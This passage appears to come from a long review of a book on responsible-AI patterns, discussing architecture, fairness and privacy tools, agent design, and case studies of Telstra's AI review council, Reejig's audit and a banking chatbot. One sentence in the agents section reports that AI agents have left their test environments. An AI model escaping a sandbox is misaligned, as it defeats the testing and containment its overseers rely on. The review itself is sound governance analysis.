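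CSIRO also presents the auditor as a way to identify liability, but comparing records isn't enough to do that. If two records conflict, at least one is wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which. Even knowing which record is wrong doesn't settle whether the manufacturer, a supplier or the factory is responsible. As CSIRO describes them, the three known uses are all ways of auditing AI models, and none involves reconstructing an accident between several machines, so they give little help with identifying liability.

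### How the pieces fit together

Chapter 7 presents a reference architecture, a general design for how the components of a type of system fit together. According to the table of contents, the chapter is about eight pages long and starts with architectural principles. Lu and colleagues write on the catalogue website that the architecture connects most of the patterns across the three layers.

*Responsible-AI-by-Design* shows when each pattern takes effect in the life of a system. Applied to a near miss with a tractor, the sequence could look like this:

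1. The validator flags the near miss, and an operator uses the mode switcher to stop Robbie from working outdoors.
2. Investigators read the black box, and the global-view auditor compares it with the tractor's records.
3. Engineers use the co-versioning registry to trace the vision model to its training data, and the bill of materials registry to find other products with the same model.
4. The team retrains the model, possibly with a federated learner, and runs the new version in a sandbox.
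5. The new version goes into service and the validator resumes its checks.

If the system still doesn't meet its requirements, the people responsible can abandon it, an option that CSIRO's *System-level Product Design Patterns* includes.

The sequence supports the system-level approach better than any single pattern does, because most of the steps depend on records from another layer. This dependence is also a weakness, because if the black box doesn't store the version of the vision model, the engineers can't use the registry to find its training data. *Responsible-AI-by-Design* lists drawbacks for every pattern, often slower performance or more work for developers. These add up when the patterns run together, but it doesn't estimate the total.

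### Techniques for one principle

Chapter 8 covers techniques for fairness, privacy and explainability, mostly algorithmic ones that the survey left out. On the website, Lu and colleagues contrast solutions for a single risk with the book's patterns, which often help with several. The black box pattern, for example, helps with accountability, safety and transparency. This contrast may explain why the techniques in chapter 8 have their own chapter.

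The survey's list of company tools gives examples of such techniques:

- For fairness, IBM's AI Fairness 360 helps developers reduce bias. A team has to choose a measure first. It might require Robbie to recognise distress equally often in distressed children from every background.
- For privacy, Microsoft's SmartNoise and Google's TensorFlow Privacy use differential privacy, which adds random noise to a calculation. In its basic form, it guarantees that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy, but usually less accurate results.
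- For explainability, IBM's AI Explainability 360 and Microsoft's InterpretML help people understand how models reach their results.

CSIRO's *Global Explainer* describes in more detail one explainability technique, which uses a set of examples to explain how a model behaves in general. The technique might reveal that Robbie's vision model relies too much on colour, but it wouldn't by itself explain why Robbie missed a particular tractor. CSIRO also classes this technique as a product pattern, so it doesn't separate techniques from product patterns very strictly.

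None of these methods covers the whole product. Even if Robbie recognised every child's distress equally well, a parent app that worked only in English could still put some families at a disadvantage.

### Foundation models and agents

The technology began to outgrow this design while the authors were still writing the book. In April 2023, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) proposed a separate reference architecture for systems built on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. They identify a "moving boundary" problem, in which a foundation model can absorb other components of the system as it becomes more capable. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary, the paper sets out the main design decisions for such a system and offers a template.

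For Robbie, this could mean that one model recognises objects, interprets instructions and plans movements. The team could no longer turn off just one of these functions with a switch between components. The bill of materials might shrink to one entry, and the supplier might not disclose the training data. Three apparently separate models might also be versions of the same foundation model, which would make shared errors more likely.

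An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through a series of steps, often by using other software. Agents were not yet common when the authors wrote most of the book. *Responsible Generative AI* (Lu, 2024) introduces a reference architecture for agents built on foundation models. The website also lists an *Agent Design Pattern Catalogue*, which the book's four authors wrote with four colleagues and published in a journal in 2025.

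The agent catalogue keeps the format of the earlier one and adds a decision model that helps designers choose between patterns. Its patterns deal more directly with how an agent reasons. For example, an agent can get feedback on its reasoning from a person or another agent. The catalogue also includes three schemes for cooperation between agents, each with a different process for accountability. Feedback from another agent has the same limit as Robbie's parallel models, because two agents that run on the same foundation model may make the same mistake.

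Agents also make the sandbox harder to rely on. By 2026, companies had disclosed cases in which AI agents left their test environments, so a team has to test whether the sandbox contains them.

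## What do the case studies show, and how was the book received?

Part III of the book moves from the imaginary US Robots to real organisations, with what O'Reilly describes as "three detailed case studies" over about 50 pages. The first two are about Telstra and Reejig. The two companies and university researchers have also described these cases publicly. Their accounts explain who checks what, but contain very little about whether the checks work.

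### How Telstra reviews its AI

Telstra, Australia's leading telecoms company, had about 32,000 staff in 2023. It helped the government develop the eight principles, and its own responsible AI policy follows them closely. According to the table of contents, chapter 9 covers policy and awareness, risk assessment, lessons from practice and future work. The *Lighthouse Case Study* (2024), from the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney (UTS), covers similar topics and came out four months after the book.

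In 2019 Telstra introduced a register of all its AI uses and a rule that a Risk Council for AI and Data must review the high-impact ones, including systems from suppliers. The Human Technology Institute describes the route for such a proposal:

1. Employees fill in the required documents and submit the proposal.
2. The risk council, which meets every two weeks, considers the risks and the effects on the people involved. It can approve the proposal, recommend ways to reduce the risks, or pass the decision up.
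3. An Executive Data and AI Council, with executives from every business function, takes the riskier cases and those that the risk council can't settle. It also gets a monthly report on approvals.
4. Significant risks go to the board's audit and risk committee, which briefs the full board twice a year.

The risk council's members come from teams such as legal, data, cyber security, privacy and digital inclusion. The council looks more workable than US Robots' committee of directors, because specialists see each proposal first and the directors hear about the serious risks.

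But a lot depends on the first screening. Suppose Telstra had 1,000 uses of AI, 50 of them high-impact, and the screening spotted 45. The other five would never reach the council, however good its experts were. Telstra is considering self-assessment for low-risk uses to speed up the process. That would make the screening matter even more, since the team that wants a tool might also rate its risk.

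Most of the lessons in the Human Technology Institute's account are about what a company needs before its council meets. One Telstra employee told the institute that "a lot of responsible AI happens before you code". A company should know what problem it is trying to solve, what data it holds, and whether it needs AI at all, a question US Robots did not ask.

Another lesson from Telstra is that software architecture can enforce a policy. If a chatbot has no access to billing records, it can't leak them, whatever its model does. This supports the book's system-level approach, although the evidence is staff experience rather than measurement. Employees also consider "the creepy factor", meaning how customers would feel about a particular use of AI, but the institute gives no example of Telstra asking them.

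AI from suppliers has been harder to govern. iTnews' *Telstra creates standards to govern AI buying, use* describes a pilot that helped Telstra identify one person accountable for each decision to buy, deploy or resell another company's AI system. But Telstra found that sharing accountability with suppliers was "not a simple exercise", and in 2024 it was still looking for better ways to deal with AI components inside larger software packages. A register of AI systems won't show that a payroll package gained an AI feature in its last update unless somebody notices and records it. The book's bill of materials should fill this sort of gap.

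Telstra has since changed the process. Its *Building Trust in the Age of AI* describes the reviewing body as an AI Risk Oversight Council, with experts in fields from engineering to customer experience. Every AI system has a named owner, and employees must complete training before using Microsoft 365 Copilot. When developing its customer chatbot, Telstra considered what data the chatbot would use, what it would tell users, and what should happen if a user was vulnerable.

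Telstra was also testing a "control plane", a platform for monitoring all its AI models. iTnews' *Telstra's new control tool to deliver more "disciplined" AI* reports that Telstra has now deployed the platform to track costs and governance in real time. This brings Telstra closer to the continuing risk assessment that the catalogue recommends.

Neither Telstra nor the Human Technology Institute reports any results. The institute quotes employees who call the review "absolutely essential", but it doesn't say how many proposals the council changed or how many approved systems later caused harm. It also doesn't compare Telstra with a similar company or with Telstra before 2019. A comparison with earlier years would need care, because a company with a register will probably find problems it would have missed without one. Most of the information comes from Telstra's own staff, who have an interest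 in the process looking good.

### What "independently audited" means at Reejig

Reejig's software combines data about employees and candidates to recommend people for jobs. Chapter 10 is titled "Reejig: The World's First Independently Audited Ethical Talent AI", and its last two headings are about the benefits of ethical talent AI and Reejig's outlook on its future. Reejig made the same "world's first" claim in a press release about a World Economic Forum award.

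Fang Chen of the UTS Data Science Institute led the audit. UTS (2020) announced it in December 2020, after the team had spent two years developing and testing the assessment process. The criteria were transparency, privacy, bias and accountability. UTS (2022) says the team surveyed more than 100 sets of guidelines to establish its principles, then tested Reejig's algorithm using data analysis, computer models and qualitative checklists.

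The four criteria correspond to only half of Australia's eight principles. They omit contestability, although anyone the software leaves off a shortlist has an obvious interest in challenging the decision. *Responsible AI* criticises algorithmic fixes for covering only a few principles, and the same criticism applies here.

Zhou and Chen (2022), in *AI Ethics*, describe a method that was probably used for the audit, since it has the same two parts and both authors worked on the Reejig project. Developers answer questions about, for example, how they protect personal data. The assessment also includes measurements, such as checks on the fairness of the data and the model. The developer then gets a summary of what it has done and what it could improve.

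Zhou and Chen acknowledge that there is no pass mark. One measure of how well an explanation reflects a model's behaviour runs from -1 to 1, but there is no agreed standard for deciding whether a score of, say, 0.55 is good enough. The checklists have the same problem. A developer may answer that it encrypts its connections to customers' systems, but somebody still has to decide whether that is enough protection.

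Hiring has one well-known threshold, the four-fifths rule, which Zhou and Chen also discuss. Under it, a tool has an adverse impact on a group if it selects that group at less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. If a tool shortlists 30 of 100 men and 25 of 100 women, the ratio is 0.83 and the tool passes. But the 25 women might consist of 20 of the 50 younger women and only 5 of the 50 older ones. The tool would then select older women at a quarter of the rate for younger women, and a test that compared only men with women would miss this. To judge an audit, readers therefore need to know which groups the auditors compared and what rates they found, but UTS's two announcements include neither.

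BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2024) discloses more about a different hiring product, a ranking tool from the company Gem. The published report states what the audit covered and left out, and has about nine pages on differences in the tool's effect on different groups. The audit is also limited, because BABL AI was examining Gem's own claims about its bias testing and the documents behind them.

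The word "independently" also needs some qualification because UTS and Reejig collaborated closely, although UTS is a separate organisation and its researchers put their names to the work. *A Survey on Ethical Principles of AI and Implementations* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proposed checklists as benchmarks for ethical AI and acknowledged a lack of ethical standards for certifying AI. Three of its six authors worked for Reejig, including the chief executive, Siobhan Savage, and UTS lists the same three people under the heading "Research team". Savage has compared relying on frameworks alone to "marking your own homework", but Reejig's own staff helped to write the paper that proposed the benchmarks.

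In the audit, people outside Reejig examined its algorithm against stated principles, which is better evidence than the company's word. The audit doesn't show that employers who use the software hire more fairly, because UTS reports no hiring outcomes and no comparison with recruiters who work without it. It also doesn't cover later versions of the software.

UTS expected the review to give customers such as Woolworths, KPMG and the New South Wales government more confidence. In the book's terms, that is a gain in trust, but customers would need to see the detailed findings to judge whether the software deserves it.

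### Diversity and inclusion

Chapter 11 appears to be guidance rather than a case study, and guidance has no outcomes to measure until someone follows it. Its headings cover the importance of diversity and inclusion in AI, a definition, a set of guidelines and a conclusion. The guidelines take up about 15 of the chapter's roughly 22 pages. No heading names an organisation or a deployment, so only two of the three "detailed case studies" seem to concern a real one.

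A framework by Didar Zowghi, who co-wrote the survey, and da Rimini gives an idea of how much ground such guidance has to cover. It divides the world of AI into four "pillars": humans, data, process and system. For a product like Reejig's, these might lead a company to ask:

- who designs the software
- whose careers appear in the training data
- whether people with disabilities test it before release
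- whether the finished product works equally well for everyone

*Responsible AI Governance* (Batool, Zowghi and Bano, 2024) used the four pillars to sort 61 studies of AI governance. Eleven studies named data as something to govern, nine named AI systems, one named the development process, and none named the people who build the systems. This suggests that guidance on who takes part in building AI would fill a gap, but it doesn't show that any particular guideline works. Only 19 of the 61 studies were empirical.

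### A chatbot for financial services

The book's four authors tested their catalogue on a more concrete product in a paper from February 2023, ten months before the book came out. Lu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Developing Responsible Chatbots for Financial Services*, follow the development of a chatbot on IBM's Watson Assistant platform. One co-author worked at the bank Westpac and another at the software company Atlassian. For each stage of development, the paper lists possible risks and matches them to patterns. These are some of the matches:

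| Stage | Possible risk | Suggested patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The chatbot's name or tone offends a group of people | User story; verifiable requirement |
| Design | The experts who write its answers have similar backgrounds | Diverse team; training |
| Implementation | Someone, or an automatic feature, configures it wrongly | AI mode switcher, so that developers approve automatic changes |
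| Testing | The test cases themselves raise ethical problems | Ethical assessment of test cases; acceptance testing |
| Deployment | A problem affects many customers at once | Continuous deployment, starting with a few users |
| Monitoring | The team measures the wrong things | Black box; independent oversight |

In one example, a team turns a user story into a requirement. An Indigenous customer wants answers in both English and an Indigenous language, so the team requires every response to come with an Indigenous language option. A tester can easily check that the option is there, but the requirement doesn't specify which of Australia's many Indigenous languages the chatbot should offer or set a standard for the translation. A chatbot that mistranslates the terms of a loan could pass the test and still harm the customer.

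The exercise led Lu and colleagues to add two patterns to the catalogue, blind testing and k-fold cross-validation. In cross-validation, a team splits its data into several parts, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the part left out, and repeats until every part has served as the test. Cross-validation is a standard method in machine learning, so its absence was a gap, which working through a real product helped to reveal.

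The authors conclude that the case demonstrates the catalogue's usefulness. The case shows that people who know the catalogue well can find patterns for the risks they think of. The authors don't report whether the patterns improved the chatbot or what they cost, and no second team built a chatbot without the catalogue for comparison. They also repeat the survey's claim that diverse teams eliminate bias, without measuring the effect. Risk assessment appears at all six stages, so part of the advice is to keep looking for risks.

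The paper opens with ChatGPT, but the chatbot in its case study is an older kind that gives answers experts have written in advance. Testers can therefore read every answer before release. They couldn't do this with a chatbot that composes its own answers, and a case study of one would have been a harder test.

Practitioners may find the problems that Lu and colleagues report from their work with industry more useful than the matching exercise. They found that companies often have separate committees for different risks, and that these committees compete for resources and have few links. They warn that a dedicated committee for responsible AI can add to this problem, which is an argument against one of their own patterns. Telstra's mixed council may be an answer, since it puts privacy and security specialists on the same body.

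They also found that most organisations lack the capacity to review each AI project in depth and so rely heavily on project teams to assess themselves. Telstra's interest in self-assessment suggests that even a large company with an established council faces this constraint.

At the time, the authors were also applying the catalogue to Data61's internal AI projects and building a tool to link it to their question bank and a database of AI incidents. The later case studies by Lee and colleagues tested the question bank, which helps a team find risks, so they are weaker evidence about the patterns, which are meant to reduce those risks.

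### Reviews, ratings and use

A full independent review of the book is hard to find, though publishers' descriptions are readily available. This doesn't show that the book was either approved of or neglected. The publisher's blurb calls it the "first practical guide" to operationalising responsible AI. That claim looks too broad, because the authors' own chatbot paper mentions guidebooks, checklists, question banks and documentation templates that already existed. Lu and colleagues describe these as ad hoc and say they don't cover the whole life of a system. The blurb's narrower claim, that this is the first book to cover the whole development life cycle, is easier to defend.

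Readers' ratings are too few to mean much. The book has four on Goodreads: two of five stars, one of four and one of two. The average is 4.0, but a single new one-star rating would lower it to 3.4.

The only written review there, by Timeo Williams in February 2025, calls it a "solid book" and a good guide for anyone in charge of responsible AI at an organisation. Williams wanted more examples from startups and from different industries. This criticism is fair, because a company with ten employees can't fill a risk council from its own specialist teams the way one with 32,000 can. Reejig is much younger than Telstra, but its chapter seems to be mainly about auditing a product.

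Researchers have used the catalogue, though this is separate from the book's reception. Batool and colleagues took its industry, organisation and team levels and added national and international ones. All three worked at Data61, so this is stronger evidence that the catalogue is useful to the authors' colleagues than that it has persuaded outsiders. The Australian government's 2025 guidance resembles the book, but both start from the same eight principles, so the resemblance isn't evidence that the book influenced the guidance.

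Pearson also sells the book as an e-textbook. This shows that it hopes to reach students, but not that any course has adopted the book. Pearson's listing is labeled "2025 update" but still describes the book as the first edition. The listing advertises features such as search and mentions no changes to the text, so the label is no reason to expect the book to cover the final EU AI Act or AI agents.
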